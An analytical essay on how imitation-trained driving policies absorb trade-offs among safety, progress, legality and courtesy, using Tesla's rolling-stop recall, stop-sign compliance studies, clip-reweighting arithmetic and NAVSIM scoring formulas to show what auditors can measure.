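# Auditing which value trade-offs an imitation-trained driving policy has absorbed

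## What an imitation-trained driving policy learns and what an audit must measure

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle that determines how the vehicle moves. It takes in sensor data and a route, and outputs a planned path or a stream of steering and speed commands. Engineers can write a policy by hand as rules and cost functions, but an imitation-trained policy is a neural network that learns the mapping from recordings of people driving. The idea is old. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) traces it to ALVINN, a three-layer network that followed roads using images from a front camera. Imitation is appealing because trial and error on public roads is dangerous, while human driving is plentiful and easy to record.

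Drivers constantly balance arriving soon, not hurting anyone, obeying the law, and staying out of others' way. A network trained to imitate them copies that balance too, though nobody writes it down. Auditing the policy means finding out from outside what balance it has learned. An audit needs an account of where the balance could have come from, and something to measure.

### What the training rewards

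The basic form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The training set consists of $N$ pairs. Each pair holds an observation $o_i$ (camera images, the car's own speed, a route instruction) and a target $y_i$, which is what the driver did next, often the path over the following few seconds. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the problem as

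$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and the loss $L$ measures how far the policy's output departs from the human's. A common choice is squared error, under which a path two metres from the human one costs four times as much as a path one metre away.

No term in this expression represents safety, progress, legality or courtesy. Squared error penalises a plan that passes half a metre closer to a cyclist than the human did exactly as much as one that passes half a metre further away. Yang and colleagues give an example from comfort, in which two paths are equally far from the human one, although one involves needless hard braking and the other is smooth. Any weighting of values that the finished policy shows must therefore have come from the recorded drivers, the selection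 of clips, or later training.

The obvious source of a policy's trade-offs is the drivers it imitates. If they roll through stop signs, the policy minimises its training loss by doing the same, a difficulty Tesla met with its own learned stop-sign behaviour. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an imitation-trained policy can stray from the rules, though its demonstrator was a program, not a person. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), a driving policy built on a model that handles images and text, on about 20,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They checked its chosen actions against three rules drawn from the UK Highway Code. On icy roads, the policy met the safe-speed rule 43.6% of the time. In scenes where it had to give way to pedestrians,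 it never began the required slowing.

Dagda and colleagues attribute the result on ice to demonstrations that themselves broke the rule, but their own figures leave some doubt. The clone's average throttle error, measured against the demonstrator, was 47%, and the later training that raised its compliance also reduced that error to about 19%. The policy broke fewer rules as it matched the demonstrator more closely, so its earlier violations probably came at least partly from imitation errors, which can look like behavior learned from the demonstrator.

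The selection of clips matters because the loss is an average, so errors in rare moments barely affect it. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *RedLight-VLA* that hard braking made up about 1.5% of the frames in their road recordings and pulling away from rest about 2.8%. They gave these rare moments more weight in training, which has much the same effect as including such clips more often, and added a side task of predicting the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. With these changes, planned paths that crossed the stop line at red, where the human had stayed behind it, fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but planned stops at green, where the human had driven on, rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

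The side task alone raised the needless stops to 4.0%, so the reweighting cannot be the whole cause, and these are single estimates without error margins. Even so, the balance between holding up drivers at green and crossing the line at red shifted, although neither change specified how many held-up drivers are worth one fewer car over the line.

Post-training alters a policy first learned by imitation, often through reinforcement learning on a score. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) still describes end-to-end driving models as mostly trained by imitation on fixed expert data, but developers increasingly add this second stage. One reason, according to *OPTED* (2026), is that reinforcement learning can optimise safety and progress directly. Whoever writes the score has to name the values it rewards. According to Yang and colleagues, developers usually set the weights inside such scores by hand, and a composite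 score can hide trade-offs among its parts.

The reward in the CARLA experiment was average compliance with the applicable rules minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrator, with no term for completing the journey. On straight road, the variant that complied best braked in 38.7% of its decisions and accelerated in 4%, compared with roughly 30% and about 10% for the other two. Dagda and colleagues read this as caution that serves the rules. It could also be timidity that would hold up traffic, and a test on recorded frames cannot distinguish the two. In either case, an auditor who examines a policy after post-training sees human habits combined with later adjustments.

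### Four values and their everyday conflicts

Four values recur in arguments about how such a policy should drive: safety (a low risk of harm), progress (getting to the destination), legality (obeying traffic law), and courtesy (giving way to other road users and not inconveniencing them). On most stretches of road, a single plan serves all four.

When they conflict, the scene seldom resembles the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whom to kill when someone must die. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argued that the puzzle distracts from the choices that matter more, namely the objectives engineers set and the way systems learn to trade one value against another. The ordinary conflicts are duller and far more frequent:

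- Safety and progress pull apart on any street lined with parked cars, where a lower speed leaves more room to stop for a child and costs everyone a few seconds.
- Progress and legality conflict behind a double-parked van, when the only way round leads into the opposing lane. They conflict more quietly wherever traffic runs above the speed limit.
- Safety and legality conflict when a cyclist swerves out of a bike lane and the car can miss the cyclist only by leaving its own lane.
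- Progress and courtesy conflict where a road narrows and two cars arrive together. A vehicle that always puts efficiency first may appear inconsiderate, as AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) observes.
- Safety and courtesy conflict on a fast road, where braking to let someone merge is kind to that driver and dangerous for the car behind.
- Legality and courtesy conflict in a narrow lane, if the only way to let an oncoming van through is to mount a pavement on which driving is forbidden.

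Traffic law settles some of these trade-offs and leaves others open. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes the traffic code and the legal system around it as reflecting the balance between safety and mobility that society demands. For example, a limit of 50 km/h where 20 would be safer accepts some risk for the sake of mobility. But the Uniform Vehicle Code, the American model from which the states adapt their own codes, requires only that speed and following distance be "reasonable and prudent". An engineer who writes a planner by hand has to choose a number for the following distance, whereas a cloned policy learns it from the gaps the recorded drivers kept.

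The law also permits some departures from its own rules. A Texas court held that leaving the lane to avoid a stray cyclist is not an offence when prudent. The defence of necessity can excuse other violations if the danger was real and imminent, no reasonable lawful alternative existed, and the harm avoided outweighs the harm done. D'Amato and colleagues use these principles to build an explicit order of priorities. The vehicle must first meet its duty of care to every road user, then avoid harm, then follow the explicit rules. It may favour mobility where the law calls for judgement and the manoeuvre carries no unreasonable risk. They hold that existing law is enough to decide the hard cases. That view is open to dispute, but critics can at least examine a written text. An imitation-trained policy has no such text, so someone must infer its order of priorities from its conduct.

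### The trade-off rate

An audit needs a quantity, because "it cares too little about safety" is not something two people can check. The trade-off rate is how much of one value a policy gives up for a unit of another. Take a street where a car could slow from 40 to 30 km/h over 100 metres. At 40 km/h the stretch takes 9 seconds and at 30 km/h it takes 12, so slowing costs 3 seconds. Suppose that slowing removes a 1 in 10 million chance of a casualty, a figure invented for this illustration. Then

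$$\frac{3 \text{ seconds}}{1/10{,}000{,}000 \text{ casualties}} = 30{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds per casualty avoided}$$

or about 347 days. A policy that slows here accepts at least that much delay for each casualty avoided.

One scene yields only a lower bound, because the policy might also have slowed for a much smaller risk. To find an upper bound, the auditor needs a scene in which the policy does not slow. If it holds 40 km/h when slowing would remove only a 1 in 20 million chance of a casualty (another invented figure), its rate lies between 30 and 60 million seconds per casualty. More scenes with risks in between would narrow that range. Inverse reinforcement learning is a related statistical method that searches for a reward under which the observed driving would be optimal.

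Even a clean measurement of the rate relies on the auditor's estimate of risk, not the policy's, so a tenfold error in that estimate causes a tenfold error in the rate. The rate also describes the policy's behavior and need not correspond to anything inside the network. The same policy may show very different rates beside a school and on a ring road, in which case no single number describes it.

### Why a missing response is hard to read

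The arithmetic assumes that a policy that holds its speed has in effect rejected the trade-off. But if a car's plan does not change as it approaches a pedestrian at the kerb, this could have several explanations. The policy may not have detected the person, or it may have predicted that the person and the car would not cross paths. It may have learned to brake on a cue that usually accompanies human braking but is absent here. Or it may register both the person and the conflict but give them little weight in the plan.

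Only the low weight is a value trade-off. The other three are faults of perception, prediction and learning, and they would remain even if everyone agreed about values. All four put the pedestrian in the same danger, but they need different repairs. For example, a better detector won't fix a policy that already detects people and drives on.

Information encoded in a driving network does not necessarily affect how the car drives. Sudhakar and colleagues could read the presence of a relevant traffic light from their model's internal state with 95.3% agreement with the car's perception system, and the light's colour with 93.7% agreement. They note that this does not show that the model uses the information to plan its path. Similarly, an auditor who finds a pedestrian encoded in the network can rule out a failure of detection, but still doesn't know whether the pedestrian affects the planned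 path.

Causal confusion, the least intuitive of the four explanations, is reliance on a cue that merely accompanies the human's action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two cloned policies that both fit the recordings well. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other has the dashboard masked and learns to brake for pedestrians. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on, and it fails on the road because the light comes on only after someone brakes.

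The dashboard is a thought experiment, but the same symptom occurs in practice. de Haan and colleagues reprint other researchers' results from the near-photorealistic world of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, comparing two cloned policies that differed only in whether they received the car's own recent path as an input. The policy with this input predicted held-out human driving better. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4, although the spread between runs was wide. An auditor who relied on the usual check, agreement with human drivers on unseen recordings, would therefore have chosen the worse driver.

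More recordings do not solve this problem if the cue accompanies the real cause in every recorded scene, because no statistic computed from those scenes can separate the two. An auditor has to intervene by switching the light on or off while everything else stays the same and seeing whether the braking changes. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on SparseDrive, a published imitation-trained planner, without retraining it. They deleted the planner's internal representation of one road user at a time and measured how far the plan moved. They then compared that influence with a geometric judgement of whether the road user could physically affect the car.

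On average, the objects that could matter had 9.5 times the influence of those that could not, but in individual frames the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one did. Suppressing the irrelevant objects changed the standard error scores by less than 0.1 metres, so those scores would not have exposed the problem. The method takes its geometry from the planner's own perception, so the audit also misses any pedestrian the planner missed. No general solution has appeared since 2019, and *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes such shortcut learning as an open challenge in end-to-end driving.

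### What an auditor may have access to

How many of the four explanations an auditor can eliminate depends on what the developer, or the law, lets the auditor have.

Driving logs provide the least evidence about a policy's value trade-offs. They record what the sensors received and what the vehicle did, so an auditor can count how often it slowed near pedestrians. The logs do not show what the vehicle would have done if those pedestrians had not been there.

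With the right to query the policy, the auditor can choose the inputs and measure the outputs, a method called behavioural probing. The auditor can also build counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one scene that differ in a single feature. If the two plans differ, the feature affects the policy's planning. If they don't, all four explanations remain possible, and the auditor needs further pairs to rule some of them out, such as pairs with the same person nearer and in better light, or already stepping into the road.

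Queries on recorded scenes are a form of open-loop testing, in which the policy's plan has no effect on what happens next. Yang and colleagues point out that such tests cannot capture accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. To test these, the auditor needs closed-loop testing, in which the policy drives in a simulator and the scene reacts. Closed-loop testing also reaches situations that the recordings lack. *RoG-DAgger* reports that a policy called SimLingo, when driving in simulation, encountered much shorter times to collision than its training data contained. How a policy trades safety against progress has consequences in such situations. However, simulated pedestrians behave the way their programmer assumed pedestrians do. Testing on a real vehicle avoids this problem, but it requires a suitable car, safety drivers and permits, which Yang and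 colleagues say are hard for most academic groups to obtain.

Access to the weights, the network's learned parameters, allows interventions inside the policy like those of Guo and colleagues. Outsiders can sometimes get this access. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes post-training built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in which the vision component stays frozen and the policy practises driving in the AlpaSim simulator. It also notes that none of the three methods closest to its own had runnable code and weights publicly available when it was submitted.

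Of the sources of evidence, only the training data can show whether a policy faithfully copies the conduct it was trained on. In the CARLA experiment, running the same rule checks on the demonstrator's actions would show how much of the clone's speeding on ice came from the demonstrator and how much the clone added.

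## Stop signs at Tesla: a written trade-off and a learned one

Rolling through a stop sign when nobody else is around saves a little time but breaks the law, and people disagree about how much it reduces safety. Tesla's driver-assistance system has handled this trade-off in two ways. Until early 2022, engineers' code allowed the car to roll through under listed conditions. In version 12, the decision came from a network trained on video of human drivers.

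### The coded rolling stop

FSD Beta was the earlier name of FSD (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human must supervise. On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent its small group of test users a release with a function called "rolling stop". It later described the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in a filing that became NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car would roll through only if seven conditions held together:

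- The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

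If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Progress took priority over legality only when the car was moving slowly and had detected nobody it might hit. Rolling through saved little time. A car that brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared takes about 2.5 seconds to go from 5.6 mph to zero and back, while a car rolling at a steady 5.6 mph covers the same distance in 1.25 seconds. Stopping therefore adds about 1.25 seconds, plus however long the car waits. The filing doesn't estimate the added risk, so nobody can calculate a trade-off rate from it.

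NHTSA staff met with Tesla about the function on 10 and 19 January 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars and disabled the function through a software update. In its notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla included Canadian cars and promised to leave the function out of later FSD Beta releases. The recall report lists the safety risk as a possible increase in collisions, and Tesla knew of no crash or injury.

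Claims Journal reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He wrote that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, with no cars or pedestrians. NHTSA pointed out that federal law forbids selling vehicles with defects that pose an unreasonable risk, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". The function also appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop.

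Much of this disagreement depends on whether the car detects everyone at the junction. Musk's defence assumes that it does. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the system treats the condition about cyclists as met, whereas a full stop would give it another second or two to detect her. The lack of reported crashes is weak evidence, because only a few thousand cars had the function for most of the time it was available and the filing does not include how many rolling stops they made. Musk could cite some research in his favour, but it concerns a different kind of junction. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a compilation of studies on the blog AZ Bike Law, quotes a report from 2000 that attributed most crashes at rural two-way stops to drivers misjudging the traffic rather than ignoring the sign. Cross traffic does not have to stop at those junctions, unlike at the all-way stops that Tesla's rule covered.

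Writing the rule down did little to expose it. Electrek's *Tesla is hit by ‘safety recall’ of all Full Self-Driving Beta cars* reports that the function went mostly unnoticed after its release, and Claims Journal reports that NHTSA raised questions after drivers discussed it on social media. But because the rule was written down, NHTSA could discuss the operating conditions with Tesla, and Tesla could switch off the function. Tesla decided to do so ten days after the first meeting.

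Some users disliked the result. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one Tesla driver complained that full stops caused "a huge traffic delay" and reported using FSD Beta less, and another found the driving less natural. These are impressions from people who chose to test the system, but they concern progress and courtesy, which the recall report does not cover.

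### Learning to stop from video

In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a 45-minute drive through Palo Alto in a car running an unreleased build of version 12. In *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Kothari (2023) reports that Musk said no line of code instructed the car to stop at a stop sign. Musk also said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ for controlling the car and version 12 had basically none. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched the public release to a fully learned system in 2024, first for city driving and then, at the end of September, for highways.

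Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk*, which Greenspun (2023) quotes at length, describes how Tesla chose the video. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, said the network would do better than the average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human graders, many in Buffalo, New York, marked the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

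That standard measures a passenger's satisfaction. A passenger would be unlikely to lower an Uber driver's rating for rolling gently through an empty junction, which may be why the network still learned to roll from the graded video. During the livestream, the car slowed at one stop sign and drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of humans actually stop. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

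The regulators' documented demand, the 2022 recall, concerned the coded function. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach*, drawing on Isaacson, also mentions a federal study of whether self-driving cars may imitate human habits that blur the rules, such as creeping at stop signs. Neither is an order about training data. The recall's remedy was to disable the function, but the test car reproduced the behaviour using a network that learns from video and has no such function to disable.

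Musk says in Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk demonstrates Tesla FSD 12 in a live stream on X* (2023) that when version 12 makes a bad decision, Tesla gives the network more video, chosen from good drivers. Tesla selects the video with a mixture of ordinary code and AI. It therefore probably searched for the rare clips in which drivers stopped fully, then added them or gave them more weight. Accounts of the drive do not include the number of clips, their weight or the resulting stopping rate, and one roll in 45 minutes is too little to estimate that rate.

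The car also started through a red light, and Musk had to take over. Electrek reported that the car had detected a green light meant for another lane. Training on clips of more law-abiding drivers would not necessarily fix this error, since the car had picked the wrong light.

### How often people stop

Elluswamy's 0.5% is a company figure, given in conversation to correct Musk's earlier figure of barely 5%, and its meaning is unclear. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes it as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at all stop signs. On that reading, someone who stops at nine signs out of ten is among the other 99.5%.

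Independent counts are mostly higher and vary widely. Feest (1968), in *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, studied obedience at California stop signs because the required act is unambiguous and easy to observe. About 15% of drivers stopped fully when there was no cross traffic. AZ Bike Law lists three later counts of voluntary full stops: 24.1% (McKelvie, 1986), 4.6% (Lebbon, 2007) and 1% (Trinkaus, 1997). The 1% figure comes from four residential junctions where the authorities had put up signs to slow traffic. Full stops there had fallen from about 37% over 17 years. A 1997 count at all-way stops in Gwinnett County, Georgia, found 7.4%.

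Studies that include junctions with other traffic present find more stopping. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of driving and type 1 diabetes, used in-car video from Nebraska and Iowa. Its main table lists 1,140 stops of at least two seconds among 3,004 encounters, or 38%, although other counts in the paper imply a lower share. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* found that nearly half of drivers at 37 stop-sign sites treated the signs as yield signs. The group campaigns for automated enforcement and ran the study with a company in that field.

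Mounce (1981) found in 2,830 observations at 66 intersections that drivers roll through stop signs mostly when the road is quiet and the view is good. Tesla's engineers wrote similar conditions into their rule for rolling stops, but capped the speed at 5.6 mph. In Feest's study, 58% of drivers rolled through at 2 to 10 mph and another 22% at 10 to 20 mph. A network that copied those drivers would have learned to roll through stop signs without Tesla's speed cap.

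### What it takes to change the habit

Suppose that 5% of clips show a full stop and 95% a roll, and that nothing else distinguishes them. A policy that reproduces the distribution of human behaviour picks each option as often as people did, so it stops at 5% of signs. To raise that share, the developer can count each stopping clip $w$ times in training. If $p$ is the share of clips with a full stop and $q$ the share of stops the developer wants, then

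$$\frac{wp}{wp + (1-p)} = q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.99$, this gives $w = 99 \times 19 = 1{,}881$, so each stopping clip must count 1,881 times as much as a rolling one. The developer could achieve the same ratio by discarding rolling clips. From a million clips, the developer would keep all 50,000 stops and only 505 of the 950,000 rolls.

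The weight depends heavily on how often the recorded drivers stopped:

| Count of human drivers | Full stops | Weight needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Elluswamy's figure | 0.5% | 19,701 |
| Trinkaus, residential junctions | 1% | 9,801 |
| Lebbon | 4.6% | 2,053 |
| Gwinnett County, all-way stops | 7.4% | 1,239 |
| Feest, California | 15% | 561 |
| McKelvie | 24.1% | 312 |
| In-car video, Nebraska and Iowa | 38% | 162 |

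A policy trained on squared error responds differently, because that loss is smallest when the policy predicts the average of what people did. If every rolling driver slowed to 5 mph, the policy would plan $0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$ mph at every sign. It would never stop and would drive at a speed that no driver in the clips chose. If the clips of full stops had a weight of 19, stops and rolls would balance and the policy would pass every sign at 2.5 mph. With a weight of 1,881, it would slow to 0.05 mph, which an observer would take for a stop. A policy that always picks the most common behaviour would never stop below a weight of 19 and always stop above it. An auditor who obtained the clip weights would therefore also need to know how the network chooses among possible plans.

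Real clips also differ in ways the network can detect, and people stop more often when there is traffic. In an invented set of 1,000 clips, 41 of 100 drivers stop at busy junctions and 9 of 900 stop at empty ones, so the overall share is still 5%. With a weight of 1,881 on stops, the policy learns to stop 99.9% of the time at busy junctions but only 95% at empty ones. Reaching 99% at empty junctions takes a weight of 9,801 on the stops there. A developer who looked only at the overall share of stops would miss this shortfall, which occurs where people disagree about whether stopping matters.

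### Side effects

A driving policy can still roll through stops when its training clips are carefully selected. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Alpamayo, a driving policy from the chip company NVIDIA. The researchers selected clips in which the human driver slowed below 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph) for at least half a second and then drove on. These clips made up about 16% of the dataset. They set aside 20,000 for testing and appear to have trained on the rest. The standard policy rolled through in 9.0% of the test clips, and after stopping it drove on correctly in only 63.8%.

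A version with a longer, compressed memory of the scene reduced rolling stops to 7.0% and raised correct departures to 68.2%, so some of the failures probably came from lost information, such as who had arrived first, rather than from a learned preference for progress. Liang and colleagues also warn that a rolling stop can score better than a correct but slightly late stop on average distance from the human path. All these figures come from open-loop tests.

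Developers can also generate the missing clips. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) inserted stop signs into computer reconstructions of real streets and trained two published VLAs, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, on demonstrations from a rule-based program. After four rounds, the share of sustained stops just before the line rose from 10.0% to 89.7% for AutoVLA and from zero to 66.7% for ReCogDrive. Needless braking at signs that applied to another approach did not increase.

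ReCogDrive learned to stop at the line, but its rate of yielding rose only from 58.8% to 59.2%. Teaching stop signs to models that had already learned to avoid pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles also weakened the earlier skill. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate in those pedestrian scenes fell from 76.5% to 66.9%, then recovered to 73.3%.

Luo and colleagues produced a larger side effect in the pedestrian task by leaving out control scenes, which had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. ReCogDrive's collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its forward progress in the control scenes fell by two thirds because it had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there. Similarly, a policy trained on stops with too few clips of drivers rightly carrying on could learn to brake at junctions with no stop sign. Clips of drivers who stop fully may also teach the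 policy their other habits, such as waiting longer before pulling away, which would add to the delays Tesla's users complained about.

### Why selecting clips is a decision about values

Someone has to decide whether a driver who rolls through an empty junction at 3 mph has handled the situation well, even if choosing good drivers to learn from can be seen as ordinary quality control. A traffic court and an Uber passenger may disagree, and the network learns whichever answer the graders apply. Using the clips unfiltered is also a choice, because it accepts the recorded drivers' balance between saving time and obeying the law. Tesla's *Article 39*, a later page about FSD (Supervised), still describes the network in value-laden terms, referring to imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans".

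The coded rule was a list of conditions and a maximum speed, so anyone reading it could ask why the maximum was 5.6 mph and not 3, or why the rule covered only roads with limits up to 30 mph. Selecting training clips leaves different records: grading instructions, the graders' marks, the code that filters clips, and the weights used in each training run. A developer may keep all of these or none, and even a complete set doesn't show how the policy will behave, because that also depends on the network and every other clip. The auditor has to measure the behaviour, for example by running the policy from before and after the change on the same set of busy and empty junctions and counting rolling stops, needless stops and time spent waiting.

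In Luo and colleagues' method, the program that generated the demonstrations contains explicit written instructions for how to stop. An auditor could read them, but they govern the demonstrations rather than the finished policy, which followed them only part of the time.

Fixing the behavior by retraining also requires choosing a target rate. Tesla could disable the coded function outright, whereas retraining changes how often the car rolls through stop signs. Suppose that each of the 53,822 recalled cars met ten stop signs a day and stopped at 99% of them. The fleet would still roll through about 5,400 signs a day. Whoever sets the target at 99% is accepting that number, and the decision may appear only in a training configuration. When NHTSA later asked Tesla about traffic violations, it defined the system under investigation as all versions of FSD, including "Traffic Light and Stop Sign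 Control", so its questions covered both the coded and the learned versions.

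## The trade-offs inside driving scores

Researchers usually rank driving policies with a single score that combines safety, progress and comfort. Public benchmarks publish the weights, so anyone can calculate how much progress offsets a given loss of safety in the score. Auditors of learned policies need those figures because some developers now train policies on the same scores used to rank them.

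### NAVSIM's first score

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. Its first competition, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) explain in *NAVSIM*, a policy receives the sensor data from one moment and submits a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements. The PDM score (PDMS), named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model, rates the outcome from 0 to 1:

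$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

The two factors in front are hard conditions, and the fraction is a weighted average of softer terms:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
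- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, holding its speed and heading would bring the car into a collision within a set time.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based reference planner could safely cover, up to a maximum of 1.
- C (comfort) is 0 if acceleration, or the rate at which it changes, exceeds a limit.

Failing the time-to-collision check lowers a plan's score exactly as much as making no progress. A plan that fails only that check scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, and a car that stays at rest with nothing else wrong scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, both of which equal 0.58.

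On a street where the reference planner covers 40 metres in the four seconds, a car that makes no progress loses four seconds, so the score's trade-off rate is four seconds of delay per failed check avoided. Slowing the imagined car from 40 to 30 km/h added at least 30 million seconds of delay per casualty avoided. Most failed checks hurt nobody, but for the two rates to match, at most one failed check in 7.5 million could lead to a casualty.

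The rate applies only at the threshold. Once a plan has failed the check, driving even closer does not lower its score further unless there is a collision.

These calculations hold only within a single scene. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages over a dataset. In NAVSIM's own results, the average components for TransFuser, an imitation-trained policy, would give a score of 80.1, but its actual score is 84.0. Its failures probably occur in the same scenes, where a plan that leaves the road already scores zero and failing another check can't lower its score further. An auditor therefore needs the results for each scene.

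### Red lights, oncoming lanes and lane keeping

The first score ignores traffic lights and stop signs. *Hydra-MDP++* proposed terms for traffic lights and lane keeping, and Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, adapted them for a second version of NAVSIM. Leaving aside a rule about human violations, their extended score (EPDMS) is

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

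HC and EC are comfort terms. HC checks that the plan continues smoothly from the car's earlier motion, and EC that successive plans agree with each other. The paper's supplementary material defines the three terms that concern traffic rules:

- TLC (traffic light compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car enters a region that the map marks as closed by a red light.
- DDC (driving direction compliance) depends on how far the car travels in an oncoming lane within one second, outside intersections. Less than 2 metres scores 1, from 2 to 6 metres scores 0.5, and 6 metres or more scores 0.
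- LK (lane keeping) is 0 if the car's centre stays more than half a metre from the lane's centreline for over two seconds, again outside intersections.

Cao and colleagues gave lane keeping a weight of 2 because they considered it harder to satisfy and "less critical". This is a value judgement that any reader can find and dispute.

The formulas imply the following costs for a plan that is otherwise perfect:

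| What the plan does in one scene | Points lost of 100, first score | Points lost of 100, extended score |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | 100 | 100 |
| Hits a static object | 50 | 50 |
| Crosses at a red light | 0 | 100 |
| Travels 6 m or more in an oncoming lane within a second | 0 | 100 |
| Fails time-to-collision | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| Makes no progress | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| Stays off the lane's centreline for over two seconds | 0 | 12.5 |
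| Rolls through a stop sign | 0 | 0 |
| Forces another driver to brake | 0 | 0 |

The extended score penalizes putting one corner of the car into a red-light region as heavily as hitting a pedestrian. Neither score penalizes rolling through a stop sign, but a full stop can reduce the credit for progress. Training a policy on these scores would therefore give it some incentive to roll through stop signs instead of stopping.

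The rule on driving direction in effect sets a speed limit for passing obstacles. A car that must enter the oncoming lane to get round a double-parked van loses nothing below about 7 km/h, because it covers less than 2 metres in a second. It loses half its score between 7 and 22 km/h, and all of it above that. Waiting behind the van scores at least 11/16, or 0.69, while passing at 15 km/h scores at most 0.5. The score therefore favours waiting over passing at that speed, regardless of how long the queue behind the car grows.

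Results on NAVSIM's public leaderboard are consistent with the formula's weight on its hard conditions. In a snapshot from March 2026, the four highest-scoring learned planners all made less progress than LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser that serves as the imitation baseline. DrivoR, the best of the four, averaged 75.4 for progress on the recorded scenes, compared with LTF's 84.1, but it stayed within the drivable area in 98.2% of them, compared with 79.5% for LTF. The lost progress took only 2.7 points off the weighted average. DrivoR's overall score was 54.5 and LTF's was 25.1. The planners also differ in design, so the score's weights may not explain the whole difference.

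### Violations that the human also committed

The formula above leaves out what Cao and colleagues call the human filter. If the human driver scored zero on a component in a scene, the policy automatically receives full marks for that component:

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the human's score on } m \text{ is } 0 \\ \text{the policy's score on } m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

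Two cases support the filter. In one, a truck hid a traffic signal from the recording car, and the dataset labelled the green light red. In the other, a driver on a narrow turn passed close to a stationary car, as people commonly do, and the time-to-collision check classed this as dangerous. Without the filter, a policy would lose points for driving correctly in either scene.

The filter can also remove penalties for bad driving. If the human driver ran a red light, any policy can run it at any speed without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may overlook important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

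The filter also has an odd effect at the van, because it can leave a policy worse off for copying a more careful driver. A human who passed at 25 km/h scores 0 for driving direction, so the filter excuses every policy in that scene. A human who passed at 15 km/h scores 0.5, so the filter excuses none, and a policy that copies this driver loses half its score.

*CodeWAM* (2026) notes that the filter applies only to recorded scenes. Cao and colleagues also test each policy on artificial views of the street from nearby positions, where no human drove and the rules apply in full. Readers comparing two published scores therefore need to know whether the filter was on and which scenes each score covers.

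### Courtesy has no term

Neither score measures courtesy. In the first version of NAVSIM, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so they cannot brake for a car that cuts in. If one of them hits the policy's car from behind, the collision doesn't count as the policy's fault, so a plan that pulls out too close in front of another driver can escape the penalty for the resulting crash.

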